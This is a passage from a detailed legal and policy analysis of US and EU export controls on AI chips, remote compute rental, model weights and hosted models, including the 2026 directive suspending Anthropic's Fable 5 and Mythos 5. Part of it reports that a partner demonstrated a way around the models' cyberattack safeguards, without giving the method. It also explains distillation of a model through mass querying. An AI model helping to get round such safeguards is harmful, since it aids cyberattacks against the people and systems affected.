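According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the exemption for American companies in the five newly listed countries requires monthly reports. The exemption concerns only the destination of the chips, so Microsoft would still appear to need a licence under section 744.24 before renting a thousand H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese customer.

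The result is probably different if the data centre is in the United States. An American company that buys chips and installs them at home is not exporting or re-exporting them, and the EAR's "in-country transfers" take place in foreign countries. BIS describes the control as one on overseas data centres. The rule therefore seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, where the 2024 customer-identification proposal would have had the most effect.

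### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000 equals about 760 H100 chips, at about 15,800 each, or 95 servers with eight chips apiece. With the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it equals about 333 chips, or 42 such servers.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, lowers the number further. Nvidia advertises a Rubin chip at 35 quadrillion four-bit operations a second for training and 50 quadrillion for running models. Its TPP would be 140,000 or 200,000, depending on which figure BIS accepts.

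| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number of chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000–200,000 | 60–86 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72. A customer renting one whole rack would take the data centre over the limit on the higher figure but not on the lower one.

The threshold limits how much capacity a customer can use at one time, but apparently not for how long, so a customer could train a large model under the limit by taking longer. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which together have a TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. The main training work took around 2.8 million chip-hours. With 760 H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed, a developer could do the same amount of computation in about five months.

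A capacity of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 sixteen-bit operations a second. Training runs use only part of a chip's theoretical speed. At 40%, a year's work comes to about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training with eight-bit numbers could roughly double the year's total. A Chinese company can thus rent enough capacity to train a serious model slowly, but not enough to run the many parallel experiments that frontier laboratories carry out.

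A customer might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers. Training one model across them would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model across them would be much easier, since each data centre can hold its own copy and serve different users. If BIS counts each unlinked site separately, the rule will restrict training a model more than running one.

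### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. The November rule is stricter because data centres need a licence to continue the service after the deadline, even if their chips arrived years ago.

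According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies accessed remotely. The suppliers have considerable support for arguing that these deployments were legal. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing fell outside its regulations. Lawler's bill is based on the premise that the existing controls did not cover remote access, and the law firm Wiley interprets the law as it stood before November as allowing it.

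The government's argument is probably strongest for rentals that resembled purchases. BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension" of a requirement that already covered chips exported "for" Chinese-owned companies. If an operator ordered chips to a Chinese customer's specification, installed them in a building used by the customer alone and rented the whole site to them for several years, officials could say that the chips were for that customer from the start. If the customer had military connections, officials could also point to the policy statement of May 2025. Either argument is harder to apply to an ordinary cloud provider with hundreds of customers.

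The answer affects what companies do before February. An operator that applies for a licence has to describe its existing Chinese business to the agency that might investigate it. This is routine if earlier rentals were lawful, but if BIS believes they were not, applying could amount to admitting a violation, and some operators may prefer to end the contracts quietly. The threat of future restrictions is more consistent with BIS changing the law than with it punishing past violations.

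### How much difference the rule may make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects the rule to "undermine" the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Wiley focuses more on the law than on strategy, and concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position on cloud computing without overturning it entirely. Most early expert commentary is also legal and deals with compliance. There are few estimates of how much rented capacity Chinese developers stand to lose.

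Large, single-customer sites in Southeast Asia are the most exposed to the rule. Their operators already need licences for new chips, cannot easily claim not to know who uses the site, and depend on a few American designers that can refuse the next order. The rule also requires foreign data centres to identify their customers, as the 2024 proposal would have required of American ones. Because providers see only an account and a payment, and exporters see even less, I expect the rule to work less well against a customer that hides its ownership and rents modest amounts through several companies.

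The rule's effect also depends on how many applications BIS approves. Under case-by-case review, it could approve most of them, which would make the rule a register of Chinese customers, or refuse most, which would make it a ban. Its approach is harder to predict because the officials who will process the licences have to interpret a text that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

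BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up computing power. But the comment period closes only four weeks before the deadline for existing services, so operators cannot count on a revised threshold before they decide whether to apply.

### Europe controls the chip, but not the rental

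If a data centre in Frankfurt rents its chips to a laboratory in Beijing, the hardware stays in Frankfurt, and the laboratory runs its own program and receives its own results. The provider has exported nothing that the EU Dual-Use Regulation covers unless it also supplies controlled software or technology.

National guidance on the cloud mostly addresses issues other than renting computing power. Germany's licensing authority, BAFA, for example, focuses on companies that put controlled technical files on servers outside the EU or let people in other countries open them. That can be an export because it makes controlled information available abroad. Selling processor time is not necessarily an export, and neither BAFA nor the Commission appears to have published guidance treating it as one.

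The Regulation's provisions on technical assistance come closer to covering rental. They define assistance broadly, as support with matters such as repair, development or testing, "or any other technical service", and include help given electronically. A lawyer could argue that renting out a listed chip is a technical service related to that chip. The more natural reading is that the provisions cover help with an item, such as teaching a customer to operate it, but not remote use of the item.

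Even on the broad reading, very few rentals would need authorisation. The provider needs one if the authorities tell it that the listed items involved may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for a military use in an arms-embargoed country, or for use in military goods exported illegally. If the provider knows of such a purpose itself, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require an authorisation. Renting chips to a Chinese company to train a commercial chatbot meets none of these conditions, regardless of the number of chips.

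EU sanctions go further against Russia. In October 2025 the EU banned European companies from supplying high-performance computing and certain AI services to Russian customers. The EU can therefore restrict computing power as a service when its member states agree. But the ban is part of the sanctions over the war in Ukraine and does not extend to China.

The EU does not require a licence to rent computing power to Chinese customers, whatever the amount, and its export controls do not require cloud providers to find out who ultimately owns the company renting their chips. A French operator that rents 1,000 H100s in Marseille to a Beijing laboratory for ordinary commercial work needs a US export licence but not a French one.

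## Can the use of an AI model count as an export under US law?

BIS has long read the EAR to mean that a person abroad who asks a hosted AI model a question and reads the answer has normally not received an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted on the opposite view when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It withdrew the order 18 days later without having published a rule.

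### The short life of the entry for weights

Until then, the only US export control written specifically for AI models was ECCN 4E091, which BIS created in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A customer renting chips at the limit BIS set in November 2026 would need about ten years to do that much training.

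Entry 4E091 covered the weights of certain models but not the use of those models. An American company that copied a covered model's weights to a data centre in Dublin would have exported them, but an Irish customer who then used the model would have received nothing that the entry listed.

BIS exempted published weights because it reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open-source development outside the controls. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since requiring a licence would achieve little if a foreign buyer could download a better model for free.

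Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). No exporter therefore ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091.

BIS deleted the control list's entry for model weights only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster confirm, although *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) dates the rescission to President Trump's return to office. The entry was therefore still on the list when the department wrote to Anthropic in June, but the department relied on other provisions.

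### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Both are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group of customers with some of those safeguards lifted.

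On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

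Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), translates the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The wording expressly included deemed exports. Lutnick gave no reasons but warned of prosecution, as the title of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) indicates.

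Officials worried that someone had found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the problem and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Rozenshtein relays this account, in which the export control was a last resort. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

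Anthropic replied that the demonstration had produced only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that no developer could yet make safeguards perfect, and that the government's standard would therefore stop every frontier company from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

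Both sides thus agreed that there was a weakness but disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic's best point is the comparison with GPT-5.5. If it is right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers, who could have used that model instead. Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that later in the month the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This makes the suspicion harder to sustain, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

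The government relented in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Albergotti and Smith reported that evening, in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), that the letter cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), places this letter one week after the first but gives dates two weeks apart. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It did not extend to Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but it came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

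On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had also added new safeguards against the weakness. Users around the world regained access on 1 July, under what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a "fragile truce".

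### What an "is informed" letter can do

An "is informed" letter is confidential, binds the company as soon as it arrives, and often precedes a published rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes BIS as using these letters increasingly often. The earlier letters concerning AI had stopped sales of chips, including the H20.

The June letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which explicitly lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies, for instance by informing a person that an export needs a licence. The Act also exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to take public comments and lets people challenge their decisions in court. The letter's secrecy and speed therefore did not in themselves make it unlawful.

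Such a letter adds a licence requirement to an export, re-export or transfer of something that the EAR already cover, but it cannot turn a transaction into an export. If a customer in Lyon receives nothing covered by the EAR when using Fable 5, the letter imposes no licence requirement on that use.

Section 4817 is also limited to technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational through an interagency process that includes public comment. BIS doesn't appear to have identified hosted models in this way.

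The letter's other legal basis, section 744.22 of the EAR, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis. But Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person regardless of country or use, which, according to Mayer Brown, no earlier control on these grounds had done. The department could reply that an intelligence officer in Beijing might easily open an account in another country, and section 744.22 does cover diversion, but the same argument would apply to almost any useful online service.

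### Does an answer transfer controlled technology?

The EAR cover "technology", which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control: the model's weights, particular answers it gives, and any access to the running model.

US export law fits model weights best, because they make the model work. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would affect engineers who handle the file and almost none of Anthropic's users.

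A control on a model's answers would affect some users. If someone in Dubai asks a model how to build equipment on the control list, and the model supplies details that no published source contains, the answer could be controlled technology, and the provider has sent it abroad. A recipe is not controlled technology, and neither is a chemistry lesson from a textbook, since the EAR exclude published information. The EAR do list technology for developing "intrusion software", which is closer to the government's concern, but with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

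Under this theory, the provider would need a licence for some answers but not others, and would have to tell them apart as the model produced them. Export rules assume a known sender passing fixed information to a known recipient, and a further analysis in Just Security concludes that they are ill-suited to systems that answer anonymous users on demand. Lutnick's letter did not distinguish between answers. It named the two models themselves, without identifying the controlled items that their answers might help someone build.

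On the remaining question, whether access is an export, the department had to contend with BIS's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 on the remote use of software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's replies, not its weights or the program that runs them.

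The department's most promising argument is based on distillation. A competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so that the copy acquires some of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Under this argument, if enough answers amount to a copy of the model, then giving access to the model releases the technology in it.

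The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of laborious reconstruction should not make a chat with Fable 5 a release. The analogy isn't perfect, because BIS expressly excluded object code and has written no such provision for hosted models. A more basic problem for the department is that distillation takes a very large number of queries. The risk of distillation might justify requiring a licence for customers who send millions of queries in a suspicious pattern, but it does little to justify requiring one for somebody who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

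Another defence of the order rests on urgency. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the case that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability the law exists to govern. On that view, officials who believe foreigners are about to obtain a dangerous capability should stop the transfer first and settle the merits afterwards. This fairly describes how emergency powers work, and it explains why an official might act before being sure of the facts. It does not explain why access to a model counts as a transfer.

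The House seems to have assumed that using an AI model remotely is not an export under current law. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had authority over remote access. Courts do not give great weight to one chamber's assumptions, but the bill still complicates any claim by the Commerce Department that it already has that authority.

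Other legal authorities would not have given the government a stronger basis. The Treasury runs American sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the Act forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury would also have had to fit a worldwide ban on users into a system built around named countries and persons. An executive order on threats to American information technology was another option, but it covers what comes into the country.

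### Foreign nationals inside the United States

The letter could treat a French engineer in Boston the same way as one in Paris only because of the deemed-export rule. That rule normally distinguishes between nationalities, so a Canadian can often see technology that an Iranian cannot. Under the June order, however, every foreign national needed a licence.

The department's case was strongest for Anthropic's own staff. Some of them work directly with the weights, and letting a foreign employee do so is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The department would still have had to show that weights are technology or source code, because the deemed-export rule covers only those. Rozenshtein warned that this part of the order could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, and the second letter then exempted them.

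The department had authority over foreign users in the United States only if a model's answer releases technology. If it does, the consequences extend beyond Anthropic to the many companies that connect a model to their own software, which sends it requests automatically. A US hospital with Fable 5 in its scheduling system, for example, would have to know whether the nurse using it held a green card. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every such connection and find out which foreign employees and contractors could use it.

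One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the directive aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers under the Act. The directive's withdrawal a week later probably weakened the case, because courts seldom rule on an order that is no longer in force, although they sometimes do if the government could easily repeat it.

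The company might also have lost in court. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. In March, commentators had predicted that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation would not survive its first review by a judge, but it was still in force in June. The textual arguments against the June order are better than the arguments for it, but a judge might well have hesitated to restore foreign access to a model that the government called a cyber weapon.

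### Are weights speech?

Even if the statute authorises a licence requirement, the requirement could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require a person to get official permission before speaking. Requiring an export licence for something expressive is almost by definition a prior restraint.

The best-known precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program and a paper describing it. The State Department, which then licensed encryption exports, refused permission for both. According to Lawfare, a district court held that the source code was speech, just as the paper was. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed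 its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's victory is therefore influential but not binding.

The free-speech argument is also stronger for source code than for weights. Another mathematician could learn how Bernstein's encryption worked by reading his program, but a reader can learn little from a model's weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers produced by training rather than written by the developer. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a group of scholars who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, agreed that the free-speech objection to it was "quite weak".

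Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models arguably count as "pure speech" because they are made out of human expression and exist to produce more of it. A court would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government would have to show a compelling interest and a restriction narrowly tailored to it. The June order would have been hard to defend as narrowly tailored because it covered so many harmless users.

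Some First Amendment protection for a model's answers is easier to defend than full protection for its weights. The legal scholar Salib argues that an AI's output is not itself protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating. But the Constitution gives weaker protection to tools and activities that help people speak and listen, and using a model can fall into that category. An American who loses access to Fable 5 loses a source of information, whether or not its output counts as speech. Foreign nationals living in the United States can generally make the same complaint, but foreign organisations abroad cannot, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that they have no First Amendment rights.

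Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech, but they would still class a limit on open release or on access through a provider as a prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that whoever designs a licensing system for weights build First Amendment protections into it without waiting for courts to settle whether weights are speech. In other licensing systems, such protections have meant definite criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick access to a judge. Lutnick's letter allowed for an individual application but gave no criteria, and its restriction would last until further notice.

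### Why published weights escape

US export law provides very little control over a model's weights once the developer has posted them for anyone to download. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes technology and software that are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting them on a public website is enough to qualify. The practical obstacle is as great as the legal one, because a licence requirement works only if an identifiable exporter has to apply, and after publication any of thousands of people can send a copy to anyone else.

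Anthropic might have cited section 734.7 in its defence, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls this a "plausible out", given how many people were using Fable 5. The defence looks weak, though, because people could use the model but nobody outside the company and its hosting partners could copy it or pass it on.

BIS could try to stop a developer just before publication by sending a letter that requires a licence to upload the weights. But under section 734.7, posting the weights takes them outside the regulations, so the developer could argue that BIS was trying to license a publication. A First Amendment challenge would also be most like Bernstein's in this situation. 4E091 avoided the conflict by exempting published weights from the start.

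R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues more broadly that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. This is persuasive for a file already in circulation, but less so for a hosted model, which its provider can shut off. Anthropic had both of its models off by midnight on the day of the letter.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reaches a narrower conclusion than R Street. Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still reduce the risks if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one. The government's actions in July 2026, during the debate over the Chinese open-weight model Kimi, fit this approach. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the government used its strongest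 trade and sanctions tools against smuggled chips and fraudulent access to hosted models, and left the open weights alone.

Controls on chips do more to limit the mass use of an open model than to keep it from any one user. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model, which is enough for a hacking group that wants one working copy. A Chinese company may rent about 760 H100s in one place without anyone needing a licence. Serving millions of customers or training a successor takes far more chips.

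### The law in December 2026

The United States has no published export rule specifically for model weights or hosted access. With 4E091 gone, unpublished weights fall under the general provisions of the EAR. A company can still need a licence to send them to an embargoed country or to a customer it knows will use them for weapons, but it doesn't need one merely because the model is powerful.

The three advisory opinions on hosted access were still on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website after the June order. The November 2026 rule does not replace them. In its press release, BIS describes that rule as covering remote access to chips and servers. If the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS would gain power over remote access to items on the control list. That list no longer has an entry for models, so to control remote access to them, BIS would have to write a new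 entry or rely on letters.

BIS could quickly write a control list entry. Mayer Brown suggests using the 0Y521 series, a holding category for unlisted items while the government works out a permanent control. A published entry would at least let every developer know which capabilities need a licence, whereas the June letter went only to Anthropic and did not explain what was wrong.

The department withdrew the order but did not renounce the authority it had claimed. It could send a similar letter to any American provider without amending the regulations, and the provider would have to comply before a court could decide whether the use of its model was an export.

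## What does the EU stop from leaving its territory?

A company in Frankfurt needs a licence to send an H100 to Dubai, Nairobi or Shanghai, and ASML needs one for every advanced lithography machine it sells to China. The EU's control list has no entry for model weights, so a developer in Paris can normally send them to a customer outside the EU without a licence, unless sanctions apply or a weapons programme is involved.

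### From the list to a licence

Annex I, the common control list, fills about 250 pages and covers items from gas centrifuges to underwater radios. Exporting a listed item anywhere outside the EU's customs territory requires authorisation. Nearly all listed items move freely within that territory, and the rules don't depend on where the buyer's parent company is based. The Hungarian subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker therefore needs no European licence to buy an H100 from a dealer in Frankfurt, though it does need a US one.

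An individual licence from the national authority covers one end user, while a global licence can cover several users and countries. Both normally last for up to two years. Under the EU's 2021 Regulation, the authority considers sanctions, foreign policy, the stated end use and the risk of diversion.

If an exporter applies for a licence in one member state but the goods are in another, the second state's authorities have ten working days to object, and their objection is binding. The licensing authority must also consult any member state that has refused an essentially identical export in the previous three years. It can still approve the export, but it has to explain why.

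Any exporter that meets the conditions can use the EU's general authorisations, which cover the least risky exports. The broadest, EU001, covers exports of most items on the control list to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. A company can use it to ship H100s from Frankfurt to Tokyo after registering with the German authorities or notifying them. Another, EU007, lets companies send much of their controlled software and technology to their own subsidiaries in countries such as India and Singapore.

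Emailing a controlled file to someone abroad is an export, and so is reading it to them over the telephone or giving an engineer in Shenzhen the password to a folder containing it on a server in Eindhoven. A customer who uses a hosted model doesn't get this kind of access to its weights, but an answer containing controlled technology could itself be an export, as under US law.

### A shorter list of chips, a longer list of destinations

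The EU added AI chips to the common list on 15 November 2025, three years after the first US controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) put them in item 3A501.a.16, which covers any integrated circuit with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more, calculated with the US formula. Item 4A507 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain such a chip.

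The older entry for powerful computers was poorly suited to AI. It uses a measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, but AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is.

The EU's threshold is higher than the TPP of 4,800 at which the upper US band begins, and the EU has no density test. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.7, which puts it in the upper US band, but it is well below the European threshold.

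| Chip | Approximate TPP | Meets the US criteria (3A090)? | Meets the EU criterion of November 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | No | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,700 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | Yes | Yes |

The two regimes differ most over older data-centre chips such as the A100, and over gaming cards. All current chips for training frontier models far exceed both thresholds. AEB's summary of the November 2026 update mentions additional integrated circuits under 3A501, but no change to the threshold of 6,000.

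The EU controls exports of fewer chips than the US does, but to more destinations. Kenya isn't in any of the country groups for which the US requires a licence for AI chips, so an H100 can usually go there without a US licence. A company shipping it from Frankfurt still needs a German licence, because Kenya is outside the EU and isn't covered by EU001, the EU's general export authorisation.

But European control mostly ends once the chip has arrived. If the buyer in Nairobi later sells it to a company in Shanghai, Germany has no general power to license the resale. It can only ask for an end-use undertaking before the first shipment and rely on the buyer to keep it. BIS, by contrast, claims authority over the resale as well.

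### Are model weights software, technology or neither?

Several entries cover software and know-how for AI hardware. Item 4D001 covers software specially designed for developing or producing computers that contain listed AI chips, and 3E001 covers the technology for developing or producing the chips themselves. Item 3D006 covers certain design software for gate-all-around transistors, the structure used in the most advanced chips. None of these entries lists trained models or the ordinary programs developers use to train them.

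Weights also fit badly into the list's general categories. The list defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. A file of weights contains numbers, which a separate program multiplies by the user's input. It would stretch the definition to argue that these numbers are instructions because they determine what the computer does.

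"Technology" is the more promising category. It means specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods, and its examples include "models, formulae, algorithms". "Models" presumably meant engineering models when officials wrote the definition. The information also has to be "required", which the list defines as peculiarly responsible for a controlled level of performance. A general-purpose model that can explain chip design among many other subjects is unlikely to meet that test.

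EU export controls might cover a specialised AI model. Item 4D004 covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate or deliver intrusion software, meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or alter how it runs. If a company trains a model further so that it writes such programs, and sends the result to a client abroad, the authorities could reasonably treat the model and the program that runs it, together, as controlled software. A general model that happens to be good at finding vulnerabilities is harder to control under this item, because it was not "specially" designed or modified for that purpose. The list also has the same exceptions as the EAR for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

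Publishing the weights removes even a specialised model from these entries, because the list exempts software and technology "in the public domain", meaning anyone can pass it on without restrictions other than copyright. It is less clear how to treat the many open-weight licences that forbid certain uses, such as military ones. Most models under these licences probably still qualify, because a ban on a use isn't necessarily a ban on passing the file on.

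The exemption currently makes little difference for ordinary open models, because their weights are not on the list. If the EU added an entry for weights and the Commission left the exemption unchanged, a developer could avoid the new control by publishing the model, much as the short-lived US entry allowed.

### When an unlisted item needs a licence

Article 4 of the Regulation is a "catch-all" for items not on the list. Like the rules on technical assistance, it covers items intended for weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, for military use in an arms-embargoed country, or for use as parts in illegally exported military goods.

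Article 4 is the most likely reason that model weights would need an EU licence. If a developer in Lyon learned that a foreign missile programme wanted its unpublished model, the developer would have to tell the French authorities before sending the file. The public-domain exemption is in Annex I, and Article 4 does not repeat it. A government might therefore, in theory, require a licence to send even a published model to such a programme, though in practice the programme would download it.

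The military part of the catch-all covers only items that go into weapons and other military goods, or equipment for developing, producing or maintaining them. It does not obviously cover training a model to analyse intelligence reports. A lawyer can also argue that the military end-use rule does not apply to China at all, because the Regulation defines an arms embargo by reference to formal decisions, and the EU's embargo on China is a political declaration by European leaders from June 1989.

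Fifteen member states, including Luxembourg and Hungary, require a licence on grounds for suspicion alone, according to the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). Belgium applies the same test in Flanders and Wallonia. Germany, France and the Netherlands, which have much of Europe's chip and AI industry, do not apply it.

Article 5 adds a catch-all control for cyber-surveillance items, which are products specially designed to monitor people covertly through their data. An unlisted item of this kind may need a licence if it could be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The Commission's 2024 guidelines mention facial and emotion recognition as technologies that exporters may have to check. A Danish company selling such a system to a foreign police force might therefore need a licence because of how the police would use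 it, regardless of its computing power. Denmark, eight other member states and part of Belgium extend this control to cases where such use is only suspected.

### How Russia's veto led to the "500" series

The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any of its 42 members, including Russia, can block a change to its control lists. According to *EU updates dual-use export control list* (2025), an article by the law firm Akin on Mondaq, Russia has vetoed additions since 2022. The members still agreed some changes in 2024, but these took effect in the EU only in November 2025.

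European governments first responded with national lists, which Article 9 of the Regulation allows for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission first published a compilation of these lists in October 2023 (University of Liège, 2023) so that other member states could use them under Article 10. The lists do not automatically apply in those states. To use the Dutch list against a particular export, for example, German authorities have to inform the exporter that it needs a licence because the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

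Governments that wanted the same controls coordinated their drafts, and in 2024 several of them, including France and Britain, adopted very similar entries for quantum computers. But they did not all act at the same time or cover the same items, so a company could need a licence for a product that a competitor in a neighbouring country exported freely. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* describes this divergence within the EU as a reason for the common list of 2025.

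The Commission can update Annex I only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes or under treaties. It had suggested a solution to this legal difficulty in a white paper in January 2024. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these commitments as a sufficient basis for the "500" series, which includes the AI chips.

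A company that lost a licence application could challenge the update by arguing that the Regulation does not cover commitments the Arrangement itself never adopted. The Commission could reply that the member states accepted those commitments, and that nothing in the Regulation requires Russia to agree. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected to the update.

Some EU countries still have their own control lists. *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, explains that Finland had controlled many of the new items since September 2024, and that most of them then moved to the common EU list. But Finland kept its own entry for AI chips, 3A901.c, which differs from the EU's. A chip that meets only the Finnish definition still needs a Finnish licence, so an exporter in Helsinki may have to apply for one when an exporter in Tallinn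 does not. Global Sanctions reports that the July 2026 compilation of national lists includes those of Finland, Spain and the Netherlands.

### ASML and the Dutch licence

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths. The best of these, called immersion machines, work at 193 nanometres and put a film of water between the lens and the silicon, which lets them print finer patterns.

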